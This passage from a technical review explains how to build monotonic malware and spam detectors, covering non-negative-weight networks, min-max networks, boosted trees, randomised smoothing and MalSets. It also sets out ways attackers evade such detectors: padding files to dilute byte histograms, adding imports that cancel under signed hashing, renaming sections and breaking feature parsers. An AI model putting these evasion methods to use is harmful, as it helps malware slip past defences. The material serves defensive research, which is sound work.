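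This better calculation ignores the activations between the layers, so it can fail if some weights are negative. Take the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1). Without the activations, the two terms cancel apart from a constant, which suggests a slope of 0. With them, the second term stays at zero until x reaches 1, so the output rises with a slope of 1 between 0 and 1. If every weight is non-negative, no path through the network can cancel another, and the network is steepest when every unit is active. *Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators* (2019) proves that, for standard norms, such a network has the same Lipschitz constant as its linear version. The result need not hold if an activation combines several values, as GroupSort does. (The "monotone operators" of mathematics are a different notion: they are maps T for which (T(x) − T(y)) ·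 (x − y) is never negative, and a quarter turn of the plane qualifies even though raising one input lowers an output.)

Neacșu used the tight bound to train non-negative networks that recognise hand gestures from electrical signals in the forearm. One network reached 92.95% accuracy with a Lipschitz constant of 0.87, while the best conventionally trained network reached 99.78%. In image classification, non-negative weights sometimes reduced accuracy much more. On a two-class task using photographs of celebrities' faces, a non-negative network reached 61.04%, compared with 90.17% for an ordinary one.

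ABBA networks, which Neacșu developed with colleagues, recover almost all of this accuracy. They allow negative weights only in the first and last layers. Each layer in between has a weight matrix made of two blocks, A and B, arranged as

[ A B ]
[ B A ]

The first layer can supply both x and −x for every feature, and the blocks carry both through the network. A weight of +2 on −x then has the same effect as a weight of −2 on x. An ABBA network reached 90.21% on the face photographs, and its Lipschitz bound is still easy to compute.

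An ABBA network is not necessarily monotonic, because its score can fall as x rises. Its middle layers are monotonic in their inputs, but one of those inputs is −x, which falls when an attacker adds content.

### Certificates for arbitrary edits

Randomised smoothing can cover additions, deletions and replacements in a single guarantee. A smoothed detector makes many random copies of a file, classifies each and takes a majority vote. Suppose each copy keeps every byte with a probability of 1% and drops the rest. If an attacker edits r bytes, the probability that a copy contains none of them is 0.99ʳ. Such a copy looks the same as one made from the original file, so the edits can change the share of copies flagged by at most

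1 − 0.99ʳ

If the detector flags 95% of the copies of some malware, the attacker must lower that share by 45 percentage points to change the majority, which takes at least 60 edits according to the formula. Even if the detector flags every copy, the guarantee covers at most 68 edited bytes. To cover 1,000 edits, the detector would have to keep fewer than one byte in 1,400, which leaves it little evidence.

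Chen and colleagues classify smoothing as a probabilistic form of local robustness. It is local because each file has its own limit, and probabilistic because the detector can only estimate the share of flagged copies from a finite sample, which a monotonic detector does not need to do. Smoothing is more suitable when a defender expects a few edits of unknown type, and monotonicity when they expect heavy padding.

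### Five properties for security classifiers

Chen and colleagues argue that neither monotonicity nor the usual stability under small changes fits every security problem. Three of them had earlier worked on verified PDF malware classifiers. Besides monotonicity and the high-confidence property, their 2021 list of global properties has three more:

- **Stability:** if only one low-cost (easily altered) feature changes, to any value at all, the score moves by no more than a constant c.
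- **Small neighbourhood:** if no feature moves by more than ε standard deviations, the score moves by no more than c · ε.
- **Redundancy:** if the low-cost features are divided into groups, an attacker must change at least one feature in every group to evade a confident detection.

The small neighbourhood property is the closest to a Lipschitz bound, but it still allows small jumps, so models built from decision trees can satisfy it. Redundancy is meant to stop a detector from depending on a single piece of evidence, which monotonicity doesn't prevent. The invented detector flags a program whose only feature is recording keystrokes, and removing that feature lowers the program's score from 3 to 0.

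Chen and colleagues divided eight low-cost features of a Twitter spam account detector into four groups: lengths of the name and profile, numbers of tweets, shares of tweets with links, and shares that mention other users. They required that changing the features in any one group not overturn a detection made with at least 98% confidence. A spammer therefore can't evade such a detection by changing only the link features, but might by changing features in two groups. The property assumes that the high-cost features, such as the account's age, stay the same, so the detector could still depend on just one of those.

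The researchers chose directions for the monotonic features by considering what spammers have to pay. They studied 6,125 advertisements for Twitter accounts on an underground forum and found that prices rose with the number of followers. They therefore required that having more followers never raise the suspicion score, so a spammer who wants to look less suspicious has to buy them. They also required that the score never fall as the share of tweets with links rises. A spammer can still lower that share by posting ordinary tweets, so the other properties matter for this feature.

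Their training method adds decision trees to the classifier one at a time, and after each addition a solver searches all possible inputs for a violation. In a small example with websites that secretly mine cryptocurrency, the solver found that a site with three background processes scored lower than an otherwise identical site with one. The method then retrained the classifier with a rule against that violation and searched again. When the solver finds no violation, this proves the property. The procedure always ends, but may do so without producing a classifier that satisfies every property.

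On the Twitter accounts, the results were:

| Model | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision trees | 87.0% | 2.3% |
| Monotonic decision trees, existing method | 86.7% | 2.7% |
| Monotonicity, new method | 83.2% | 3.2% |
| Stability | 86.0% | 2.1% |
| High confidence | 86.1% | 2.6% |
| Redundancy | 85.5% | 3.2% |
| Small neighbourhood | 83.9% | 2.5% |
| All five properties | 81.6% | 2.4% |

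The model with all five properties had almost the same false positive rate as the ordinary one, so the drop of 5.4 percentage points in detection is a fair measure of their combined effect. On the mining websites, a model with four properties still caught every malicious site, but its false positive rate rose from 0.3% to 3.2%. Chen and colleagues call such losses in performance modest, but about ten times as many false alarms could be a serious problem for a tool that checks every page a user visits. Training the Twitter account models also took a median of 29 hours, compared with one minute for ordinary trees.

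The experiments confirm that monotonicity and stability are separate properties. On all three datasets, the existing method's monotonic trees failed the stability test, and the models trained for stability were not monotonic. The protection from stability also depends heavily on the constant c. For Twitter accounts, c was 8 and the threshold was 0. Under the usual conversion of scores to probabilities, a score of 8 means a 99.97% probability of spam, so stability alone would not prevent a spammer with a lower score from escaping detection by changing a single feature.

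### Stability while a program runs

For a detector that watches a program as it runs, stability can also mean that the verdict doesn't switch back and forth as new evidence arrives. Chistyakov and colleagues built the Kaspersky detector so that its verdict can only strengthen. Each line of its log records an event, such as writing a file, and its arguments, such as the file's name. The detector links events to the arguments that appear with them, then extracts patterns, each consisting of a set of events and all the arguments they share. New lines can add or extend patterns but can't remove them.

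The detector turns each pattern into 300 numbers using only non-negative weights. To summarise the whole log, it takes the largest value of each number across all patterns, because new patterns can lower an average or a minimum but not a maximum. It also counts 382 common groups of events, and these counts can't fall as the log grows. Both sets of numbers go into a monotonic classifier.

Chistyakov and colleagues trained the models on 2.9 million logs and tested them on another 1.2 million. They measured AUC both on complete logs and in real time. For the real-time measure, they used the highest score a program reached at any point, because a detector acts as soon as the score crosses the threshold.

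| Model | AUC, complete logs | AUC, real time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.999998 | 0.511 |
| Monotonic, linear | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| Monotonic, deep network | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| Monotonic, min-max network | 0.994 | 0.994 |

On complete logs, the ordinary network wrongly ranked about 2 in every million pairs of one benign and one malicious program, and the best monotonic model wrongly ranked about 6,200. In real time, the ordinary network did little better than chance. Its score rose and fell as the log grew, so benign programs could look malicious before later events lowered their scores. The real-time result comes from a random sample of only 1,000 logs, because scoring every stage of a log is slow, but the gap is far too large for sampling error to explain.

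Chistyakov and colleagues argue that training the ordinary network on partial logs wouldn't solve the problem, because partial logs have no clear labels. Malware may run harmlessly for a long time before it attacks, so the early part of its log isn't yet evidence of anything malicious.

A monotonic score also shows which events caused a detection. As one program encrypted a victim's files, rewriting and renaming one after another, its score rose and crossed the threshold after about 350 events. Stopping the program then would have saved only the files it had not yet encrypted.

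The disadvantage is that if a legitimate installer triggers a false alarm in its first minute, nothing it does later can clear it. This matters less if the detector stops programs immediately, since an ordinary detector that did so would not receive the later evidence either. It matters more if the detector only warns an analyst, who could otherwise wait for the score to settle. New events can raise the score but never lower it, so a false positive rate measured on short logs is a minimum for the same programs when they run for weeks.

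## Making a model monotonic everywhere

Premise 4 is that the score never falls when the constrained features rise. This must hold even for feature lists unlike anything in the training data, so tests on sample files can't establish it. The designer can either build the model from parts that cannot violate monotonicity, or train an ordinary model and then try to prove that it is monotonic.

### Neural networks with non-negative weights

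A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant b, and passes the sum through an activation σ:

σ(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

If no weight is negative and σ never decreases (ReLU and the S-shaped sigmoid never do), raising an input can't lower the sum, so it can't lower the unit's output. That output is an input to the next layer, where the same argument applies, and so on up to the score. The constant b can be negative because it doesn't depend on the inputs.

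Training would normally push some weights below zero. To prevent this, developers train an unrestricted number v and use |v| or v² as the weight. Herzog and colleagues use log(1 + eᵛ), which is always positive. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) calls non-negative weights the oldest and simplest way to make a network monotonic, and traces them to a 1993 paper by Archer and Wang.

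The same paper summarises a method by Runje and Shankaranarayana (2023) for constraining only some features. In the first layer, the weight is |v| for a feature that should never lower the score, −|v| for one that should never raise it, and v for an unconstrained feature. All weights in later layers must be non-negative, because the inputs to those layers mix constrained and unconstrained features. The method adds no parameters.

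### What these networks can compute

A network with non-negative weights and only ReLU activations can compute only convex functions. A function is convex if, between any two inputs, its graph never rises above the straight line joining the graph's points at those inputs. ReLU is convex, and adding convex functions with non-negative weights or applying ReLU to the result gives another convex function.

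This is a serious restriction when the features are counts. Suppose a detector should flag programs that encrypt at least 4 files and delete at least 4. A program that encrypts 10 files and deletes none may be an archiving tool, and one that deletes 10 and encrypts none may be a disk cleaner. A program that does 5 of each is halfway between them. If the score is convex and both legitimate tools score below the threshold, the third program must score below it too.

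The restriction matters less for yes-or-no features, since no list of 0s and 1s lies between two others. The unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), for example, outputs 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. A network that adds up the outputs of one such unit for each suspicious combination can represent any monotonic yes-or-no rule, but it may need a huge number of units. Mikulincer and Reichman's *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (2022) shows that monotonic networks can need many more units than ordinary ones to approximate the same monotonic function.

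Min-max networks can also represent non-convex functions. They compute several linear functions with non-negative weights and divide them into groups. They then take the largest value in each group and the smallest of those results, or the reverse. Taking a maximum or minimum preserves monotonicity, so the output never falls when an input rises. In the example, the smaller of the two counts is 0 for both legitimate tools and 5 for the suspicious program, so a threshold of 4 separates them.

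Min-max networks can represent any monotonic rule for counts up to some limit. Among the lists that the rule flags, take those that dominate no other flagged list. The rule then flags x exactly when x dominates at least one of these minimal lists p, or

max over p of [min over i of (xᵢ − pᵢ)] ≥ 0

The inner minimum is at least 0 when every feature in x is at least as high as in p. The outer maximum is at least 0 when this is true for at least one p. Chistyakov and colleagues' most accurate monotonic detector was a min-max network.

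Bounded activations such as the sigmoid also lift the restriction, but they make training harder. A sigmoid is almost flat when its input is large, so training can barely adjust the weights that feed into it, and non-negative weights make large inputs more likely. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto add in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) that a network of bounded activations has a bounded output and so can't continue a rising trend beyond the training data. This is a bigger problem for forecasting than for malware detection, where the score only has to cross a threshold.

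Sartor and his co-authors prove that ReLU is enough if the layers alternate between it and its reflection, −ReLU(−x), which equals x for negative inputs and 0 for positive ones. Four layers with non-negative weights can then match any monotonic function at any finite set of points. The proof ranks the points by the function's value and builds the network one layer at a time:

1. Each unit in the first layer separates a point from one ranked above it.
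2. The second layer combines these separations into regions. Each region contains one of the points and none ranked above it.
3. The third layer combines the regions into one unit per point, which is active at that point and at every point ranked above it.
4. The last layer adds up the active units, each weighted by the increase in the function's value from the previous point in the ranking. These increases are never negative, so the weights aren't either.

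The same result holds for four layers of ordinary ReLU units if every weight is zero or negative. Each layer reverses the order of its inputs, so each pair of layers preserves it. For example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has two negative weights, but it rises until x reaches 1 and then stays level. The slope of a ReLU network with non-negative weights can never decrease as x increases, so such a network can't compute this function.

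These results show that a suitable network exists, but training may not find it. If all the constants b start at zero and the inputs are positive, a first layer of ReLU units with non-positive weights outputs only zeros, and training has nothing to work with. Sartor and colleagues therefore propose a layer that allows weights of either sign:

W⁺σ(x) + W⁻σ(−x) + b

W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones. As x rises, σ(−x) falls or stays level, and multiplying it by a negative weight turns any fall into a rise, so both terms are monotonic. The researchers tested the design on five public datasets, none of which involved an attacker. It predicted heart disease with 94% accuracy, compared with 89% for a non-negative sigmoid network and 75% for a min-max network. On the two other classification tasks, the three designs were within two percentage points of each other.

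### Boosted trees

A decision tree sorts inputs into groups with a series of tests called splits. A split might test whether a program imports more than 20 functions. Each final group, or leaf, has a number, which is the tree's output for inputs in that group. Boosted trees add up the outputs of many trees, with each new tree trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. A sum of monotonic trees is monotonic, so training only has to keep each tree monotonic.

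The usual method starts by checking each candidate split on a constrained feature. It computes the best value for the inputs below the cut-off and the best value for those above, and rejects the split if the value below is higher, however much the split would improve the fit.

Checking each split on its own is not enough, because later splits can still break the order. Suppose a tree first splits on whether a program records keystrokes, with values of −1 for no and 1 for yes. It then splits both groups on whether the program deletes backups:

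| | Keeps backups | Deletes backups |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't record keystrokes | −1.5 | 2 |
| Records keystrokes | 0.5 | 1.2 |

All three splits have their values in the right order. But a program that deletes backups scores 2, and adding a keystroke recorder lowers its score to 1.2.

The method prevents this by passing bounds down the tree. After the first split, it takes the midpoint of the two values, which is 0. Leaves below the "no" branch can be at most 0, and leaves below the "yes" branch must be at least 0. The leaf with a value of 2 becomes 0, so adding a keystroke recorder now raises the score from 0 to 1.2. Every later split passes on the bounds it received, and a split on a constrained feature adds a new one.

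The whole tree is monotonic. Two inputs that differ only in one constrained feature follow the same path until a split on that feature separates them, if one ever does. After that split, the input with the lower value can only reach leaves with values at or below the midpoint, and the other can only reach leaves with values at or above it.

The midpoint rule is stricter than necessary. In the example, the leaf with a value of 2 could have been set as high as 1.2 without breaking the order, so lowering it to 0 loses some accuracy. But the rule takes little computation to apply, and it covers every possible input.

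### Constraining only some of the layers

Negative weights can carry useful evidence, so designers have a reason to constrain as few layers as possible. But constraining only the output layer of an ordinary network doesn't make it monotonic. Suppose a hidden unit computes ReLU(3 · keystrokes − 2 · installer text) and has an output weight of 1. Adding installer text to a keylogger lowers the unit's output from 3 to 1, so the score falls even though the output weight is positive.

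Herzog and colleagues measured the effect on DeepDrebin, an Android malware detector with two hidden layers of 200 ReLU units each. They used a white-box attacker, which at each step adds the piece of benign code that lowers the detector's score most, and a blind attacker, which adds pieces at random without knowing which features the detector uses.

| Layers with non-negative weights | White-box attack success rate | Blind attack success rate | F1 without attack |
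|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 49.5% | 0.375 |
| Output layer only | 100% | 51.3% | 0.175 |
| Every layer | 0% | 0% | 0.131 |

Constraining only the output layer cut F1 by more than half, which was most of the total loss, and gave no protection, even against random additions.

Constraining only the earlier layers also fails. Added content then can't lower any hidden unit's output, but it can lower the model's score by raising the output of a unit with a negative weight in the final layer.

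### MalSets and max-pooling

Herzog and colleagues designed MalSets so that only its final layer needs non-negative weights. The detector receives an Android app as a set of text strings, each naming a feature such as a permission or a function call. For each string separately, a general-purpose text encoder from OpenAI produces 3,072 numbers, and a small network with unconstrained weights reduces them to 200. MalSets then applies max-pooling, which takes the largest value in each of the 200 positions, called channels, across all the app's features. Chistyakov and colleagues' detector summarises a log in the same way. The final layer adds up these 200 maxima with non-negative weights.

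An invented example with two channels shows why the small network can have negative weights:

| Feature | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sends text messages | 3 | 0 |
| Reads contacts | 1 | 2 |
| **Largest values in the original app** | **3** | **2** |
| Help pages, added by the attacker | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| **Largest values in the padded app** | **3** | **2.5** |

The help pages have a low value in channel 1, but the 3 from sending text messages is still there and is still the largest. In general, if S is the app's original set of features, o is the added set, and r gives the largest value in each channel, then

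r(S ∪ o) = max(r(S), r(o)) ≥ r(S)

With final weights of 1 and 0.5, the score rises from 4 to 4.25.

The final layer still needs the constraint. With weights of 1 and −2, the same addition would lower the score from −1 to −2. When Herzog and colleagues left the final layer unconstrained, the white-box attack succeeded 96.5% of the time, but with the constraint it never succeeded. The attack couldn't lower any channel, so without the constraint it worked entirely by raising channels that counted as evidence that an app was benign.

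Adding up the values in each channel also gives a monotonic score, as long as the small network can't output negative numbers. A version of MalSets with sums was never evaded either, but its F1 was slightly lower. A disadvantage of sums is that many weak signals can add up to as much as one strong signal. With max-pooling, an added feature changes a channel only if its value exceeds the largest one already there. For a typical app, 67% of the pieces of benign code available to the attacker changed nothing.

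The argument depends on MalSets processing each feature separately. If the small network processed all the features together, an added feature could change the numbers for the original ones, and the largest value in a channel might fall. The attacker must also leave all the original features in place, as premise 2 requires.

Because MalSets reads features as text, it can also use features that first appear after training. In Herzog and colleagues' data, 85% of the distinct strings in the test period never occurred in the training year. A detector with a fixed list of features ignores such strings, but MalSets gives them values as it does any others. The guarantee covers them too, because it doesn't depend on what those values are. MalSets had the highest F1 of the monotonic detectors compared, but it scored lower than the same design without the constraint.

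### Penalties instead of constraints

A strict constraint also rules out some useful evidence. *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (Kouzemtchenko, 2018) gives the example of a rule that flags programs with features A and B but not C. An attacker can defeat this rule by adding C, so a monotonic network can't learn it, even if the rule is accurate on unaltered malware. Kouzemtchenko tried relaxing the constraint to see whether a network could keep some of these rules and still resist attack.

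Kouzemtchenko used the same network design as DeepDrebin and an older collection of 129,013 Android apps, 5,560 of them malicious. The simulated attacker could only switch on features from an app's manifest, the file that declares its components and permissions. The attack made the unconstrained network misclassify 96.7% of the malware but never succeeded against the network with strictly non-negative weights. Both networks missed 6.29% of unaltered malware, but the constraint raised the false positive rate from 0.21% to 0.75%.

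The relaxed version allowed negative weights, which gave up the guarantee, but added a penalty for them to the error that training minimises. One penalty, N1, equals the size of the negative weight, and the other, N2, equals its square. Kouzemtchenko tried many combinations of the two. The best network used only N1, and it did worse than the strictly constrained network on every measure: it was easier to evade, missed more malware and raised more false alarms. On the most natural reading of his results table, the attack succeeded against it 18.86% of the time.

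N2 alone gave no meaningful protection. A likely reason is that squaring makes the penalty on small weights negligible. A weight of −0.01 adds 0.01 to N1 but only 0.0001 to N2, and an attacker who switches on 100 features with that weight lowers the sum by 1. Kouzemtchenko suspected that later layers were also a problem, because they can multiply a small negative weight by a large positive one. He tried penalising the negative values that pass through the network instead of the weights, but this didn't help much.

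He also tested defensive distillation, which trains a network on the smoothed outputs of another network. Distillation only hid the information that the attack used to choose features. Attack success rates were as low as 3.4%, but when he gave a distilled network altered malware that had evaded the undefended one, 95.3% of it went undetected.

Other training penalties target the score directly, as Sill and Abu-Mostafa's hints did. Later methods penalise negative slopes at the training examples. They work with any network and add little computation, but Sartor and colleagues point out that they usually enforce monotonicity only near the data. This may be enough for a model of house prices, because future houses will mostly resemble past ones, but not for a detector whose attackers can keep adding content.

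### Checking a finished network

A developer could instead train an ordinary network and then check whether it is monotonic. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, shows that for ReLU networks this check is co-NP-complete, which puts it in the same complexity class as certifying robustness. Two inputs are enough to prove that a network is not monotonic, since anyone can run the network on both and see the score fall. Proving that no such pair exists is much harder, and no known method is fast for every network.

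The proof turns a classic hard problem into a question about monotonicity. Take a logical formula with many true-or-false variables, and ask whether any assignment of values makes it true. Wurm builds a ReLU network g whose output is always 0 if no assignment does and reaches 1 if one does. He then adds an input t between 0 and 1 and defines

M(z, t) = ReLU(g(z) − t)

If g is always 0, M is also always 0 and is therefore monotonic in t. If g(z) is positive for some z, then raising t from 0 to g(z) lowers M from g(z) to 0. M is therefore monotonic in t exactly when no assignment makes the formula true, so a fast general check for monotonicity would also be a fast way to determine whether any assignment makes the formula true.

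Wurm notes that earlier work on rules extracted from networks had already established the result for ReLU. His proof needs only ReLU activations, and he extends it to sigmoid networks, for which the check is at least as hard and probably harder. The result concerns the worst case, so a solver may still handle a particular network quickly. The result also means developers can use existing robustness solvers to check monotonicity.

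Checking the signs of the weights is far easier. A DeepDrebin network with 10,000 features has about 2 million weights, and a computer can check them all in a fraction of a second. If none is negative, the network is monotonic on all 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible feature lists. The sign check can reject a monotonic network, such as 1 − ReLU(1 − x), but it never passes one that isn't monotonic. Wurm concludes that it is reasonable to build networks to be monotonic because checking them for monotonicity is difficult.

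Monotonicity by construction can also reduce the computation needed for other checks. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, want to prove that a system such as a traffic network never enters an unsafe state. They train a network to separate the system's starting states from the unsafe ones so that the system can never cross from one side to the other. Because both the network and the system are monotonic, it is enough to divide the continuous range of states into finitely many cells and check only the boundaries. Under mild assumptions, the number of simulations grows only in proportion to the number of state variables. They used the method on a system with 13,659 state variables.

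### Searching for violations during training

Another approach is to look for violations during training and correct them. Chen and colleagues did this with boosted trees for their five security properties. In *SMiLE*, Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi (2025) did it with neural networks for monotonicity and other properties that compare the outputs for two inputs.

A SMiLE model has a main network of any size and two much simpler models that compute a lower and an upper limit for each of the main network's outputs. If an output falls outside its limits, the model replaces it with the nearer limit. A final linear layer then computes the score. To look for violations, a solver ignores the main network and lets its outputs take any values within the limits. If no violation is possible even then, the real model has none.

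After an initial phase that sets up the limits, training alternates between fitting the data and searching for pairs of inputs that violate monotonicity. Each pair adds a penalty, which grows until training removes the violation. The last phase only repairs the remaining violations. The model is guaranteed to be monotonic only if a final search proves that no violations remain. If the search runs out of time, the developer gets only an upper limit on the size of any violation, so padding might still lower a malware detector's score.

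Francobaldi and colleagues tested monotonicity on nine artificial tasks, in which models learned single-input functions of the form x + α · sin(ωx). All nine functions rise overall, but eight also dip repeatedly. All nine final models were proved to have no remaining violations. Such a proof would be much harder to get for a malware detector with thousands of features, because the solver's search gets harder as the number of inputs grows.

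A further limitation is that a SMiLE model with a proof of monotonicity can be no more expressive than the simple models that set its limits. The solver's search allows the two inputs in a pair to be identical, and it chooses the main network's outputs for each independently. If the limits are apart at some input and the score depends on where the output falls between them, the solver can choose the values that give the highest score for one copy and the lowest for the other, and then report that the score has fallen. A model can therefore pass only if the limits meet wherever they affect the score, but then they determine the score completely and the main network contributes nothing. This limitation does not apply to robustness, where the property allows the score to change by a small amount, so the limits can stay apart and the main network can still affect the score.

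## When adding content lowers a feature

A classifier that is monotonic everywhere still gives no protection if adding harmless content lowers its feature values. This violates premise 3, and many standard malware features can be lowered this way.

Suppose a detector flags a file if one suspicious byte makes up at least 20% of it. A malicious file of 1,000 bytes contains that byte 300 times, so its share is 30%. The attacker adds 1,000 other bytes. All 300 suspicious bytes are still there, but they are now 300 out of 2,000, or 15%, and the detector misses the file. In general, if the byte appears k times in a file of n bytes, adding m other bytes changes its share from k/n to

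k / (n + m)

and a large enough m brings this as close to zero as the attacker likes.

### Proportions and averages

Shares like this are part of the most common feature set for Windows malware. In *EMBER*, Anderson and Roth (2018) released features from 1.1 million Windows files and code to extract the same features from any other file. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) still describes EMBER as a standard feature definition in academic work.

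EMBER's code counts how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs in a file and divides by the total, which gives a histogram of shares that add up to 1. A second histogram, also of 256 shares, combines byte values with the entropy of the surrounding bytes, a measure of how varied they are. The two histograms supply 512 of the 2,351 numbers in the original feature list.

If a histogram's features are shares that add up to 1, one can rise only if another falls. Any addition that changes the histogram therefore lowers at least one feature, even if the attacker picks the added bytes at random.

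Requiring a linear classifier to have non-negative weights on a complete histogram doesn't rule out any set of verdicts it could otherwise give. Suppose the histogram records the shares of three byte values, and the classifier gives them weights of 3, 0 and −2. Because the shares add up to 1, adding 2 to every weight raises every file's score by exactly 2. A classifier with weights of 5, 2 and 0 and a threshold 2 higher therefore gives the same verdicts. It has no negative weights, but padding a file with the third byte lowers the score by as much as before.

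Using counts instead of shares would fix this, because adding other bytes leaves a count of 300 at 300. EMBER's raw data contain the counts, and Anderson and Roth converted them to shares because file size is already a separate feature. But a large legitimate program contains more of almost every byte value than a small piece of malware. A monotonic classifier that uses only counts has to score the large program at least as high whenever all its counts are higher.

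Adding content can also lower an average. EMBER includes the average length of a file's readable strings, ignoring any shorter than five characters. An example file from Anderson and Roth has 170 such strings with an average length of 8.17. Adding 170 strings of five characters would lower the average to 6.59, and adding long strings would raise it. Reversing the direction of the constraint doesn't help, because the attacker can move the feature either way.

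Newer versions of the feature set have the same weakness. The third version, introduced in *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), keeps the histograms and adds more ratios, including the size of a section divided by the size of the whole file. Appending data to a file lowers that ratio for every section already in it.

Adding words to a message can also lower the features a text filter uses. scikit-learn's *Feature extraction*, part of the documentation for a Python machine-learning library, describes tf-idf, a common way to turn documents into numbers. It gives a word a high value if the word is frequent in the document and rare in others, and by default the library then scales each document's values so that their squares add up to 1. In the documentation's example, a word that appears three times has a value of 1 in a document with no other words, but 0.55 in a document that also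 contains a second word twice. A spammer could therefore lower the value of every suspicious word by adding unrelated ones. Adding other words doesn't lower features that only record whether a word is present.

### Hashed features with signs

A program can import functions with any names, so a feature list can't reserve a place for each name. EMBER's code uses hashing, which computes a position in a fixed-length list from the name. It uses 1,024 positions for imported functions, 256 for the libraries they come from, 128 for exported functions and 150 for the sizes and entropies of sections. These groups make up 1,558 of the original 2,351 features.

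Two names sometimes get the same position. scikit-learn's hashing tool also gives each name a plus or minus sign so that these collisions cancel out on average. A name with a minus sign lowers the number at its position. In an example in *sklearn.feature_extraction.FeatureHasher*, "dog" has a count of 1 in one record and 2 in another, and the hashed values are −1 and −2.

Adding an import with a minus sign therefore lowers a feature. If an import that the malware needs has the same position and a plus sign, the two cancel and the feature is 0, as if the program imported neither.

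EMBER's hashed features very probably have signs. Anderson and Roth used scikit-learn's implementation, which uses signs by default, and they don't mention turning them off. scikit-learn's documentation describes signs as particularly useful for lists of fewer than 10,000 positions, and all of EMBER's lists are shorter than that.

Without signs, adding imports can only raise a hashed count, so the count satisfies premise 3. Colliding values then add up instead of cancelling, so a harmless import raises the score if it shares a position with a suspicious one. EMBER's section features would still be fragile without signs, because their positions depend on the section's name. Renaming a section moves its size to a different position and lowers the number at the old one. The malware still runs because Windows ignores section names.

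### Inputs cut off at a fixed length

Some detectors read only the first part of an input to save time and memory, so adding content can lower even a count. Suppose a detector counts the suspicious bytes in the first 1,000 bytes of a file and finds 300. If an attacker can insert 1,000 harmless bytes ahead of them, the count falls to 0. Adding the same bytes at the end would not change the count, so premise 3 still holds for content added there, but not for content added earlier.

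The same applies to a detector that reads only the first few hundred events in a program's log. Adding events to the end of the log can't lower its features, but malware can push its harmful actions past the cut-off by performing enough harmless ones first.

The simplest repair is to read the whole input. Another is to flag every input longer than the limit. This rule is monotonic because additions never make an input shorter, but it also flags every large legitimate program. A developer could instead split the input into segments, score each one and keep the highest score. Herzog and colleagues point out that in an earlier segment-based spam filter, adding words to a segment could still lower that segment's score.

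Features can also disappear because the extraction software fails. When their software can't parse a Windows program, Joyce and colleagues extract only general file information, string features and the two histograms. Files in other formats get the same reduced set, which leaves all but the first 696 of the 2,568 numbers at zero. Added content that broke the parser but still let Windows run the program could remove most of the evidence. A detector can guard against this by treating a parsing failure as a suspicious feature.

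### Eight attacks on two sets of features

Gimenez and colleagues measured how much the choice of features matters. They needed real programs to attack, but EMBER contains only features, so they used another collection with 100 malware samples from each of 670 families. They added 16,611 legitimate programs from a standard Windows installation and public software repositories. They trained each model on 12,000 legitimate programs and 12,000 malware samples from 120 families. The test malware came from the other 550 families, so the models had to recognise families that were not in the training data.

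They compared EMBER's features with 40 hand-picked features that an attacker without the malware's source code would find hard to lower. These include the number of sections, the number of statically imported functions and signs of tampering, such as a removed signature.

For each model and feature set, Gimenez and colleagues ran eight black-box attacks on each of 200 malware samples that the model had flagged, with a limit of 60 seconds per attack. In the results below, a sample counted as resistant if all eight attacks failed.

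| Model | AUC, EMBER | Resisted, EMBER | AUC, 40 features | Resisted, 40 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 91.6% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 100% |
| Monotonic network | 87.4% | 71.5% | 69.0% | 100% |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 97.5% | 75.0% | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| Monotonic boosted trees | 92.7% | 73.5% | 76.2% | 100% |
| Random forest | 96.2% | 81.0% | 94.6% | 98.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 88.6% | 0% | 83.7% | 93.5% |

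(A random forest averages the verdicts of many separately trained decision trees. Nearest neighbours gives a program the label most common among the training programs most similar to it.)

On EMBER's features, monotonicity gave no protection. The monotonic network resisted attack on 143 of the 200 samples, compared with 164 for the ordinary network. The two kinds of boosted trees differed by only three samples, which could easily be chance. The monotonic network may have done worse because the constraint stops a model from using benign evidence in most features but not in histograms, where a low share of one byte shows up as a high share of others. The model may then depend more on the features that are easiest to manipulate. Gimenez and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

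The hand-picked features made every model much harder to evade, whether or not it was monotonic. Nearest neighbours improved most, from 0% to 93.5%, with no change to the method. On these features, the experiment could measure almost no benefit from the constraint, because the attacks beat the ordinary boosted trees on only two samples and the ordinary network on none. The constraint also made the network much worse at ranking malicious programs above benign ones. With an AUC of 69.0%, the monotonic network wrongly ranked 31% of pairs of benign and malicious programs, about three times as many as the ordinary network.

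### Keeping only features that attacks don't lower

Picking features by hand takes an expert who knows what attackers can do. Gimenez and colleagues tried to automate the choice using 1,033 examples of altered malware. For each one, they subtracted the features of the original program P from those of the altered program T(P):

δ = φ(T(P)) − φ(P)

The perturbation vector δ has a negative number for each feature that the attack lowered. The selection method keeps a feature only if its number isn't negative in any of the examples.

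This rule removed all of EMBER's byte features and about 98% of its string features. A random forest trained on the remaining features still had an AUC of 95.2%, and none of the 200 samples evaded it. It did better on both measures than the random forest with hand-picked features, which Gimenez and colleagues had considered the best compromise in their first experiment.

The rule depends entirely on the 1,033 example attacks, so it keeps any feature that none of them lowered, even if a different attack could lower it easily.

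### ERDALT: learning safe combinations

Dropping a fragile feature also discards the evidence in it, and sometimes a combination of fragile features is safe. Gimenez and colleagues give the example of malware that creates files. Its author can replace calls to the function CreateFile with calls to an equivalent function, CreateFileEx. If the malware makes five such calls, the replacement has this effect:

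| | CreateFile | CreateFileEx | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original malware | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| After the replacement | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The selection rule would drop the CreateFile count because adding content lowers it. The sum doesn't change, so a monotonic classifier can use it safely. Incer and colleagues used the same idea when they merged static and dynamic imports by hand.

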